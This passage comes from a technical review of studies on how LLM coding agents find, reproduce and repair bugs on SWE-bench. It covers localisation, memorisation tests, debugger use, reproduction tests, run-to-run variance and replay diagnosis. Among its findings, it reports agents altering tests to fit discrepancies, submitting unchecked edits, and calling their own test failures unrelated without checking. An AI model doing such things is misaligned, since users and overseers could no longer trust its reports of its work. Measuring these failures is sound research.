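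Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches on these tasks with the reference patches. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, but never submitted a passing patch. They attribute ten of the failures to poor judgement about the code's structure. The agent typically treated the symptom in one part of the program while the cause was in another. In the other two tasks, it abandoned a correct repair partway through or used the wrong commands for TeX, a typesetting language.

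One of the twelve, matplotlib-23476, concerns the resolution of saved figures in the plotting library Matplotlib:

1. On a high-resolution screen, such as an M1 Mac's, Matplotlib doubles a figure's DPI (dots per inch) and keeps the original value in `_original_dpi`.
2. When a program saves the figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, a method called `__getstate__` stores the doubled value.
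3. When the program loads the figure, Matplotlib doubles that value again. Repeated saving and loading takes the DPI from 200 to 400 to 800.

The developers added three lines to `figure.py` that restore the original DPI before saving. The best agent spent 61 steps on the task, found `figure.py` and understood the DPI doubling. But it tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that handle the display. It made the same kind of mistake as Agent B, which found the faulty function and then repaired the code around it.

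Mehtiyev and Assunção count this as correct localisation because the agent found `figure.py`. It is a miss by the edited-file measure, and a judge working mainly from the patch, like the one Fan and colleagues used, might have said the agent failed to find the file. Two studies can therefore report different localisation rates simply because one counts opened files and the other counts edited ones.

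Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the twelve failures. These tasks have an average of 2.42 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 1.24 for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. On one Django task, the agent followed the repair suggested in the issue, but the developers had redesigned the code. A human who trusted the issue might also have failed. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks that o3 could not solve consistently, and tasks that 19 agents failed could well have similar faults. OpenAI did not publish its labels, so nobody can check how it classified these twelve.

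The 19 agents also predate the strongest current models. Claude Opus 5.5 left only 25 of the easier tasks unsolved in Liu and Han's runs, though those 25 could include all twelve. Before treating the twelve as a limit on what agents can do, an analyst should look them up in a current model's results and read the failing tests for any still unsolved.

### What a file hit leaves out

Even when an agent picks the right file, it may not have understood the code. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, tested this by changing the file paths that models see. They began with rerankers, models that put a list of candidate files in order. For each task in SWE-bench Lite, a keyword search selected 100 files. One reranker was trained on paths and up to 50 opening lines of each file, and another on paths alone. The table gives the share of tasks on which each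 ranked a right file first:

| Reranker | Original paths | Meaningless paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths and code | 57.0% | 39.7% |
| Paths only | 55.7% | 0.3% |

With the original paths, the reranker that could read code scored almost the same as the one that could not. Even a reranker that saw code often relied on the paths. When Chen and colleagues swapped the paths of the correct file and a randomly chosen one, leaving the code in place, the reranker chose the wrong file, which now had the correct file's path, in 63% of the cases it had previously got right.

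Fifty lines is often too little to reveal a bug, so Chen and colleagues also tested systems that could search the project and read whole files. They counted how often the first file each system named was right, on 193 tasks:

| System | Original paths | Meaningless paths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with search and reading tools | 188 | 188 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the same tools | 142 | 92 |
| Moatless with GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
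| Agentless with GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |

Agentless narrows down the project's directory tree before it reads any code, so without the file names it had no basis for choosing where to look. Moatless relies more on searching the code, and its performance fell much less. GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well without the names. Analysts can run the same test to find out whether an agent depends on file names, provided that they change the paths everywhere the agent can see them.

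A file may contain dozens of functions, so a file hit can leave much of the search unfinished. On a separate collection of Python issues, Chen and colleagues found that only 45% of file hits led to the right function. The models chose from function names and a short summary of the file, without seeing the functions' code. A stronger model that ranked the same candidates as a list did about 36 points better than one of the weaker models, so the low figure is partly due to the models and the selection method.

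How much finding the right function matters depends on how much code the agent may edit. When Qwen3-14B could rewrite only the function it was given, it succeeded in 23 of 90 attempts with the right function and one of 176 with a wrong one. In a separate set of attempts, the model was given the whole file and could edit any part of it. It succeeded in 18 of 67 attempts when the earlier search had picked the right function and 15 of 117 when it had not. This gap is smaller and may be due to chance. Most coding agents can open and edit any file, so they have even more opportunity to recover from a wrong first choice.

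Perfect localisation does not guarantee a repair either. Kim and colleagues gave the repair stage of Agentless the exact locations from the reference patches and used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the patches. The repair stage solved 45.9% of the tasks with these locations and 38.1% with locations from their own search agent. With that model, better searching could have added at most about eight points, and more than half of the tasks would still have failed.

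### Naming the file without seeing the code

The paths-only reranker picked a correct file for more than half of the tasks without seeing any code. It could have done so by matching words in the issue with words in the paths, so the result does not show that it had memorised the answers. For example, it could match a report about a failed login to `auth/login.py` without having seen the project before.

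Testing for memory therefore requires withholding most of the clues. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) does this with SWE-bench Verified issues, which experts split into pieces ordered from broadest to most specific. The model starts with the task's identifier and a few pieces, and receives more in each round. It cannot see the project's files, the reference patch or the tests. The researchers then sort what it recalls into four categories: nothing valid, the affected files or symbols, the logic of the repair, and details of the actual patch or tests. A model that names an obscure file after one vague sentence is probably remembering it, but a model that names the file only after reading the full report may have worked out the location.

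*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that a model that has memorised a patch applies it in the wrong place when it misjudges where the bug is. A trace that shows the wrong location can therefore still contain a memorised repair.

Comparing models' results on a benchmark with their results on other tasks gives indirect evidence of memorisation. According to *What's in a Benchmark?*, Liang and colleagues found that models such as o3-mini could repair most SWE-bench issues but did worse on issues from elsewhere. As with the gap on SWE-bench-Live, memory is only one possible explanation, because the file names in the other issues may also have been less informative.

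Memory could also have contributed to GPT-6.1 Sol's 188 hits out of 193. Hiding the paths shows that the model did not need the file names, but the code and issues were unchanged, so it may still have recognised them. Repeating the test on bugs reported after the model's training would separate recognition from search.

### Debuggers and short programs

A debugger pauses a running program so a developer can step through it and inspect its variables. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, tested whether current agents benefit from one. They planted 610 faults in 144 short solutions to programming exercises. Each fault was a change to a single expression, such as a wrong operator or a number off by one. They also rewrote the faulty programs without changing their behaviour, such as by renaming variables or restructuring loops, so the code would look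 less like code in the training data.

Agents with three models had to name the faulty line. They could either only read the code, choose whether to run and debug it, or use the same tools with an instruction to gather evidence before answering. On the rewritten programs, the shares of correct answers were:

| Model | Reading only | Optional tools | Instructed to use tools | Runs with optional tools that used the debugger |
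|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 6.2% |

The agents found almost every fault by reading the code. On the programs with restructured loops and conditions, about 70% of the new errors by GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 came from wrongly identifying the fault as a condition that the rewriting had wrapped in a double negative. The condition looked suspicious but worked correctly, and running the program could show this. Instructing the agents to use the tools removed more than 60% of these two models' remaining errors, but the agents processed 15 to 27 times as much text.

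When the tools were optional, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran short scripts rather than the debugger, while GPT-6 Luna usually used no tools. The lack of a debugger session in a trace is therefore not a sign of a careless search.

These results apply only partly to repositories. The typical faulty program had about 13 lines, so a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. The agents had a precise description of what the program should do and were told that it contained exactly one fault. A SWE-bench project is tens of thousands of times longer, and its bug reports are often vague. Daxerer and colleagues warn that their findings do not extend directly to projects with many files, incomplete descriptions or faults that involve several statements.

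Repairs that span several files are a particular gap. *BenchChecker* examined 61 bugs that models had fixed, 49 of which needed changes to only one file. Of 25 bugs that models failed to fix and whose patches they had not seen before, 15 needed changes to several files. Debuggers may also be more useful in repositories. In an earlier study that Daxerer and colleagues cite, access to Python's debugger on SWE-bench Lite tasks lowered GPT-4o's repair rate but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

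The last stage of the search is the part most likely to carry over. Once the search has narrowed to a short function whose intended behaviour is clear, a current model will probably find a wrong operator without running any code. But each planted fault in the short programs has a single known location, so these programs do not test the kind of decision the agent faced in matplotlib-23476, which was whether to change how figures are displayed or how they are saved.

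## Checking how the agent reproduces the bug and repairs it

An agent that has found the faulty code still has to write a repair and check that it removes the bug. The most direct check is a reproduction test, a test or script that triggers the reported bug and so should fail on the original code and pass after the repair. The project's existing tests mainly catch new bugs introduced by the repair, so a run can end with every check passing even though none of them tested the reported bug.

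### A checklist for one trace

The table applies six questions to the invented size-parsing run.

| Question | Size-parsing run |
|---|---|
| Did the agent make the reported bug appear before its first edit? | Yes. At step 3, `parse_size("512")` crashed, as the user had reported. |
| Did the same check succeed after the edit? | Yes. At step 5, the script printed `512`. |
| Did the check compare the result with an expected value? | No. The script only printed the result, so the agent had to judge it. |
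| Did the agent run existing tests that cover the changed code? | Partly. It ran one test file, although `cli.py` also calls the function. |
| Did the agent investigate any tests that still failed? | No tests failed after the edit. |
| Did the last check come after the last edit? | Yes. |

A reproduction script has to fail because of the reported bug. If it fails because a package is missing, the agent has not reproduced the bug, so the analyst should compare the error with the one in the bug report. Comparing the script before and after the edit can also show whether the agent changed the test to make it pass. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed runs on engineering simulation code. In 12.0% of them, the agent had changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy. In 6.0%, it edited the code after testing and submitted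 the new version without checking it.

Agents also dismiss test failures, often without checking whether their own changes caused them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten agents build software features in stages, and 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of these, the agent said that the failure was unrelated or had existed before its changes, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321. In a trace, this check often appears as a command that sets the agent's edits aside, such as `git stash`, followed by the test.

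### Replaying the agent's checks

An agent that writes its test after the edit may never run it on the original code, so the trace does not show whether the test could have detected the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, find out by running each check again on other versions of the code:

1. They save the project's files as they stood when the agent ran the check.
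2. They separate the agent's tests and scripts from its changes to the program.
3. They add only the tests and scripts to the buggy code and to the developers' fix.
4. They run the agent's command on both versions, and again on the agent's own version to see whether the result is stable.

Xu and Wu discard unstable results and set aside checks that cannot run on one of the versions, for example because they import a function that the agent added. Each remaining check that passed for the agent falls into one of four groups. The examples below come from different possible repairs of the size-parsing bug, and the last column shows each group's share of the 2,548 passing checks they could classify.

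| Example of a passing check | Buggy code | Developers' fix | What the check shows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_size("512")` returns 512 | Fails | Passes | The reported bug is gone | 39.5% |
| `FACTORS[""]` equals 1, after the agent adds that entry | Fails | Fails | The agent's particular change is in place | 14.5% |
| `parse_size("2K")` returns 2048 | Passes | Passes | Existing behaviour still works | 44.8% |
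| `parse_size("512")` raises an error, after the agent decides to reject plain numbers | Passes | Fails | The agent's repair contradicts the developers' | 1.2% |

The bottom two groups, which make up 46.0% of the checks, could not have detected the bug, but most of these checks were still useful for catching new damage. More worryingly, in 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch after one or more passing checks, none of which could distinguish the buggy code from the repaired code. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem isn't confined to old agents.

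Replaying a script that only prints a value can give a misleading result. If a bug produces the wrong size instead of a crash, a script that prints the size finishes normally on both the buggy and the fixed version. Checking only whether the command succeeded would suggest that the script cannot detect the bug, so the analyst should compare the printed values too. Such scripts are common. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in test files written by five models, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which check a condition automatically, by roughly three to one or more for every model.

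### How often reproduction tests work

Ceka and colleagues examined testing by the five agents in their flow graph, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The fixed-workflow agents wrote a reproduction test for nearly every task because their designers had built in a step for it. The open-process agents mostly did so less often. Ceka and colleagues also checked whether the tests from Agentless and SWE-agent reproduced the bug, and only 41% to 57% did. Counting reproduction scripts without reading their output would therefore greatly overstate how often these agents reproduced the bug.

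Ceka and colleagues call a patch overfitted when it passes the agent's own reproduction test but fails the benchmark's tests. They report overfitting for 17% to 26% of SWE-agent's patched tasks and 4% to 5% of Agentless's, and attribute the difference to Agentless's structured workflow. But Agentless's patches also passed its own tests less often, so fewer of them could count as overfitted. A fairer comparison would divide the number of overfitted patches by the number that passed the agent's own test. Some of the failures may also be due to unfair benchmark tests.

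Agents differed even more in which existing tests they ran. Ceka and colleagues counted a test file as relevant if it contained any of the task's pass-to-pass tests. AutoCodeRover always ran relevant tests because it runs the whole suite by default. Agentless ran them in 45% of cases and MASAI in only 4%, although both ran some existing tests on most tasks. The checklist therefore includes whether the agent ran tests that cover the changed code, since an unrelated test can pass whatever the patch does.

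### Samples, temperature and location

Ceka and colleagues also tried to improve the reproduction tests. In the 2025 version of the study, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 issues. Generating more tests for each issue, or raising the temperature to make them more varied, did not help when the issue was vague. Adding the likely location of the bug to the prompt raised the number of successful tests for sphinx-8475, an issue in the documentation tool Sphinx, from 5 to 29 out of 30. It did not change the results for the other issues.

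For the 2026 revision, Ceka and colleagues ran larger experiments, using Claude Sonnet 4 in Agentless to write tests for 50 issues. Higher temperatures made the results slightly worse. With 40 tests per issue, 46.0% reproduced the bug at the lowest temperature and 42.3% at the highest. The extra variety mostly produced new kinds of error. Eleven issues failed at every setting, which they attribute to vague descriptions. If the report doesn't describe the faulty behaviour, the model may repeat the same guess in all 40 tests.

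Adding the location helped more widely than in the earlier experiment. Successful tests rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500, and results improved on 27 of the 50 issues, including seven the model had never reproduced before. The average gain still depends heavily on a few issues. One SymPy issue went from 1 success to 30, which accounts for 29 of the 83 additional successes. The location can also mislead the model. On django-11880, successes fell from 17 to 9, a larger drop than the "minor declines" the paper describes.

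When an agent's reproduction test fails to trigger the bug, the analyst should check whether the agent had already opened the faulty code. If it had not, poor localisation may explain the bad test. If it had, the bug report may be too vague, or the agent may have misunderstood it.

### Whether agents' tests improve their repairs

Agents that write more tests do not necessarily solve more tasks. In the runs that Chen and colleagues studied, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These are different models, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions and compared each model with itself on the same 500 tasks:

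| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in text processed as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved tasks is statistically significant. The tests may still have been useful, because the data for Kimi K2 Thinking are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The instructions also applied only to new test files, so an agent could still run the project's tests or try out the code with a one-line command. The safest conclusion is that many of these test files used a lot of resources and made little difference to the pass rate.

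Better tests may not help much either. In an experiment, Xu and Wu told the agent after each passing check whether it also passed on the buggy code. In another group of runs, they gave the agent only a general reminder to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported bug.

| | No message | Reminder | Result on the buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs submitted with passing checks, none able to detect the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
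| Tasks solved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The feedback improved the agent's evidence but had no detectable effect on its repairs. Perhaps most of the patches with weak evidence were already correct, or the agent could not repair the wrong ones even with a better test. On a smaller set of tasks with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder seemed to help as much as the full feedback had helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the replay result had no detectable further effect.

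A test can also fail before the edit, pass after it and still be wrong. Suppose the size-parsing agent wrongly treats a number without a unit as kilobytes. It sets `factor = 1024` and writes a test that expects `parse_size("512")` to return 524,288. The test crashes on the original code and passes on the patch, so the trace looks like a reproduction and repair. A reader can find the mistake only by comparing the patch with the developers' fix or by reading the requirement carefully.

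Several studies suggest that this happens often. In the staged feature tasks set by Wang and colleagues, 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% when the agent's test had failed. The agent's test was therefore only a weak guide to whether the hidden tests would pass. Among stages not preceded by a failed one, they also found 239 in which the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests for the new behaviour failed. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. Xu and Wu cite a 2026 experiment that suggests one cause. In it, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis found that models that had seen a faulty implementation wrote tests that caught fewer faults.

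Revising a patch until it passes generated tests can increase overfitting to those tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports an experiment on 220 patches that failed such tests. After revision, 22 passed, but overfitting increased. It remained high even when the model received only the pass/fail results and could not read the tests.

An agent's tests don't always repeat its mistakes, though. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a strong agent whose programs passed every hidden test but whose own tests had gaps. For example, it correctly tied certain identifiers to a user's account but never tested this. When the researchers planted a fault in that code, all the agent's tests still passed. The tasks had precise specifications and the agent solved all of them, so the study could not show how it would test a requirement it had misunderstood.

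An outside check can give the agent information that its own tests may lack. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents completed 51% of the sequences on average. This rose to 59% when, after each failed request, they received a message saying only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair their work. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of the failures with that message, and between a quarter and a half when it named the failing test.

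### Comparing the patch with the developers' fix

Ceka and colleagues describe agents' patches differently in the two versions of their study. In the 2025 version, they stress small, local edits. They compare 192 passing patches with the developers' fixes and class 28% as exact clones, 51% as modified versions and 14% as unlike the fix. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, they say that agents often write "verbose, overfitted patches". The revision compares 1,498 passing patches, and the share unlike the developers' fix ranges from 43% to 68% depending on the agent. The two comparisons used different sets of patches, so the higher figures do not show that agents' patches became less like developers' over time.

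The average patch sizes in the revision explain much of the apparent conflict. These figures are for 424 tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agents' model:

| Author of the patch | Lines changed | Files changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 38.7 | 1.26 |
| Agentless | 22.0 | 1.01 |
| AutoCodeRover | 23.0 | 1.03 |
| SWE-agent | 101.5 | 2.96 |
| OpenHands | 474.2 | 5.18 |

Agentless and AutoCodeRover made small, local edits, while SWE-agent and OpenHands wrote verbose patches. The average patch sizes include failed patches and newly added files, and OpenHands left almost four new files per patch. A few enormous patches probably raise OpenHands' average too, since it changed more lines on average on easy tasks (857) than on hard ones (260). An analyst comparing patch sizes should first remove leftover scripts, then report the median.

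The revision provides less support for the word "overfitted". Its abstract describes patches that pass existing tests without solving the underlying problem, but its overfitting rate counts patches that pass the agent's test but fail the benchmark's tests. The extra tests written by Wang, Pradel and Liu are better evidence for the abstract's claim.

A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, but its length matters to the people who review and maintain the code. On one Astropy task, the developers changed 7 lines, while an agent wrote 53 lines of fallback logic and extra checks. If a patch exactly copies a long and unusual fix, it may have come from the model's memory, though two programmers could easily both write a short line such as `factor = 1`.

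### Why tasks with more fail-to-pass tests have lower pass rates

Ceka and colleagues found that all five agents solved significantly fewer of the tasks with two to five fail-to-pass tests than of those with at most one. They suggest that additional tests constrain the agent and make overfitted patches less likely. But agents on SWE-bench never see these tests, so additional tests cannot change the patches agents write and can only cause more of them to fail at grading.

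Even if the tests reject more patches, the rejected patches may not be overfitted. A task with several tests may require a larger repair or several separate changes in behaviour. If an agent had a 70% chance of meeting each of three independent requirements, it would meet all three only 34% of the time. Some of the extra tests may also be unfair, like those in OpenAI's audits.

Ceka and colleagues respond to the objection about difficulty by showing that both groups of tasks have nearly the same spread of estimated repair times. That helps, but the time bands are broad (one runs from 15 minutes to an hour), and the estimates don't measure the size of the repair or the number of behaviours it must change. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since the twelve small repairs that no agent made also had more fail-to-pass tests than similarly small ones that every agent made. However, a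 ten-line repair can still involve several requirements.

Individual test results could help separate these explanations. If most failed patches pass some of the fail-to-pass tests and miss others, the additional tests are catching incomplete repairs or enforcing extra details, and an analyst can read the failing tests to find out which. If most failed patches fail all of these tests, a single test would have rejected them too, and the tasks are probably just harder. The grader already runs each test on each patch, so this comparison requires no new agent runs.

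## Explaining why runs succeed or fail

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparing successful runs with failed ones. A behaviour that is more common in failed runs may have caused the failures, but a harder task or a weaker model may have caused both the behaviour and the failures. Comparing runs matched on task or model can rule out some of these explanations. Testing a suspected cause directly requires changing it and running the agent again. A method called replay does this for one step of one run.

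### Run length

Early trace studies found that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues expected this because they reasoned that an agent without a solution gets stuck and follows unproductive paths. They found the pattern in all three of their agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied a larger collection and found it in all 19 agents, whose failed runs were 14% to 112% longer. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, which it is more likely to fail.

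Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore compared runs on the same task. Of the 500 tasks, 416 were contested, which means some agents solved them and others failed. On the contested tasks the difference reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two agents attempt three tasks:

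| | Easy task | Middling task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps, solved | 44 steps, solved | 60 steps, failed |
| Weak agent | 24 steps, solved | 36 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones. The strong agent's successes average 37 steps and its failure took 60, while the weak agent's success took 24 and its failures average 43. But the two agents' results differ only on the middling task, where the successful run took 44 steps and the failed one 36. Run length has no effect on success in this example. Both patterns arise because harder tasks take longer and the strong agent works longer on every task.

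The reversal is therefore not evidence that longer runs are better. Comparing runs on the same task removes the effect of difficulty but introduces differences between agents. Removing both effects would require successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task.

An experiment by Fan and colleagues gives some direct evidence, because switching on planning, their scaffold's to-do list, changed how long the agents worked:

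| Model | Median turns without planning | With planning | Solved without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 5 | 40 | 13.6% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 108 | 74 | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68 | 53 | 69.0% | 68.6% |

The smallest model often stopped before editing anything, and it solved more tasks when it kept going. The two stronger models mostly dropped checks they would have made after their edits, and their success rates fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. A to-do list may help in other ways too, but the effect of a longer run evidently depends on what the agent does with the extra steps.

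### Habits of the more successful agents

Since length is ambiguous, Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at how agents spend their steps. They calculated rank correlations across the 19 agents, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and −1 that they are opposite:

| Habit | Correlation with pass rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
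| Spending more of the run on validation | +0.50 |

In one example, two agents each took 32 steps on the same Astropy task. One, using the model Kimi K2, read the code first, tried several patches that failed and eventually passed a test. The other, SWE-agent with GPT-4, made an edit at step 1 and then alternated between patches and runtime errors until the end.

These correlations are calculated across 19 agents, not across the 9,374 individual runs, and the agents differ in much more than their habits. The agent with Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks. With the much newer Claude Opus 4.5, the first edit came at about step 9 and the pass rate was above 78%. The newer model may read first because it is better at programming in general, in which case making the older model delay its first edit would achieve little.

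Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could watch the first ten steps and stop runs that start editing too early. This would identify weak agents, which pass rates already do, but it wouldn't predict which runs will fail. They also found that each agent kept much the same habits whether the reference patch was small or large, and that Claude 3 Opus edited at the very start in all cases. The monitor would therefore flag nearly all of that agent's runs, including those about to succeed.

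The evidence that validation causes success is also weak. One agent, Trae with a Doubao model, spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and still solved 78% of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues told models to write more or fewer test files, the number of solved tasks hardly changed. The stronger models in the planning experiment performed almost as well when they checked less. Validation may still matter on particular tasks, but a correlation across agents cannot show which ones.

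### Model or scaffold

Mehtiyev and Assunção also asked whether success depends more on the model or on the scaffold. Within SWE-agent, changing the model moved the pass rate by up to 51.5 points. Changing the scaffold mattered less, and the gap shrank with newer models:

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Gap in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent and OpenHands | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent and OpenHands | 3.8 points |
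| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands and Sonar | 0.9 points |

Mehtiyev and Assunção then counted how often two agents had the same outcome on a task. Agents with the same model but different scaffolds had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, except those using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched on 71%. Agents with the same scaffold but different models matched on 47% to 88%. They conclude that the model is the main influence on both success and behaviour.

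The shrinking gap depends on which scaffolds they compared. A third agent, from EPAM, also used Claude 4 Sonnet and solved 76.8% of the tasks, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent. Comparing those two agents would make the gap in the second row nearly three times as large. The last row also compares a different pair of scaffolds from the first two rows.

The agreement figures also partly reflect the pass rates. SWE-agent solved 15.1% of tasks with Claude 3 Opus and 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Even if the second agent solved every task the first did, their outcomes would differ on 51.5% of tasks, so they could agree on at most 48.5%. The lowest agreement figure for a shared scaffold, 47%, is close to that limit. The models ranged from weak to strong, while the scaffolds were all good enough for their makers to submit to a leaderboard. A wider range of scaffolds could have made the scaffold look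 more important.

Fan and colleagues widened the range by taking parts of a scaffold away. In one test, they replaced its dedicated tools with a plain command line:

| Model | Solved with all tools | Solved with the command line only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% |

Mistral Medium 3.5 and Nemotron-3 550B had almost equal scores with the full set of tools. Without the full set, Mistral lost 23 points, while Nemotron gained nearly four and cost less than half as much to run. A stronger model therefore does not always depend less on its scaffold.

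The way a scaffold handles a long history can matter even more. When Fan and colleagues limited the context to 32,000 tokens and let runs end once they exceeded it, Nemotron-3 550B solved 6.4% of the tasks. It solved 51% to 58% when the scaffold shortened the history instead. With four times as much context, the difference was only five to eight percentage points. Lewis found a similar effect, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026). With the same model and a tight context, changing how the scaffold managed that context raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

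The two sets of results are compatible. Finished scaffolds already manage the context and supply workable tools, so a strong model does about equally well in many of them. But a missing or badly matched part of the scaffold can still lower performance by more than a new model generation raises it.

### Variation between identical runs

Chance also affects outcomes. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The pass rate was stable, between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the solved tasks changed. One run solved 17.94% of the tasks on average, and two runs between them solved 23.89%. The second run therefore solved 5.95% of the tasks that the first had failed, and on average the reverse was true of an equal share:

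tasks with different outcomes in two runs = 2 × (23.89% − 17.94%) ≈ 12%

Two runs of this agent would agree on about 88% of tasks. Agreement between newer agents that share a model is similar, at 85% to 93%, so much of their disagreement could be due to chance.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on a larger scale. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination on SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 traces. The best and worst of ten runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted even at a temperature of 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the server groups and processes requests, can still change a token. Two runs usually diverged within the first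 few percent of their text, after which each step built on a different history.

They also report two measures that are more informative than an average. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Devstral-2, in a minimal scaffold, solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run. Its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%, so five attempts would include both successes and failures on about 27% of the tasks. For the weaker DeepSWE-preview, the figure was about 37%.

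On such tasks, a single failed run is poor evidence that the agent cannot do the work. Before looking for the cause of a failure, an analyst should run the agent on the same task several more times. If it fails every time, as all 19 agents did on twelve small repairs, the failure is systematic. If it sometimes succeeds, the analyst can compare its successful and failed runs to find the step where they first differed. Studies that compare different agents lack such well-matched runs.

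Newer models' results can still vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work on changing web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for several models. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose grades were only 0.001 apart. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this spread.

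Smaller differences between agents take more runs to detect. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies about nine runs of a benchmark to detect a two-point gain in pass rate and 36 to detect a one-point gain. A comparison on a single task can require many more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the range of the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and a reliable comparison would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing. A few traces from each of two agents are therefore unlikely to reveal why one is slightly better.

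### Replaying a run from one step

Repeated runs show whether a failure is systematic, but not which step led to it. Replay tests a step by returning to the moment before it, changing the action and letting the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this to score diagnoses of failed runs. Their agents handled refunds, recalls and stock records in a simulated online shop, not code, but the method is general:

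1. Choose a failed run and a step that may have been decisive.
2. Start from the original state and repeat every action before that step, checking that every output is identical to the recorded one.
3. Carry out a replacement action and show the agent the result.
4. Let the same agent finish the task on its own, and repeat this five times.
5. Return to the same step, carry out the agent's original action, and again let it finish five times.

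The last step is the placebo. An agent may succeed the second time simply because it got another try, so the score subtracts the successes that it has without any correction:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

In one case, an agent took 44 steps to handle a customer's claim for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. GPT-6 Luna chose step 43, where the agent had sent the email, and wrote another. The agent then succeeded in four of five continuations, against one of five with its original email:

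4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, or 60 points

A replacement can also make a run less likely to succeed. When Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund amount at step 42, none of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the original refund, which gives a score of −60.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the replacement because the chance of unaided recovery varies along the run. When Canale and Soulis repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, compared with about 4.5% at the steps that Grok 4.7 chose. In the refund case, the placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43, possibly because restarting at step 42 let the agent write its email again.

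### How little five continuations prove

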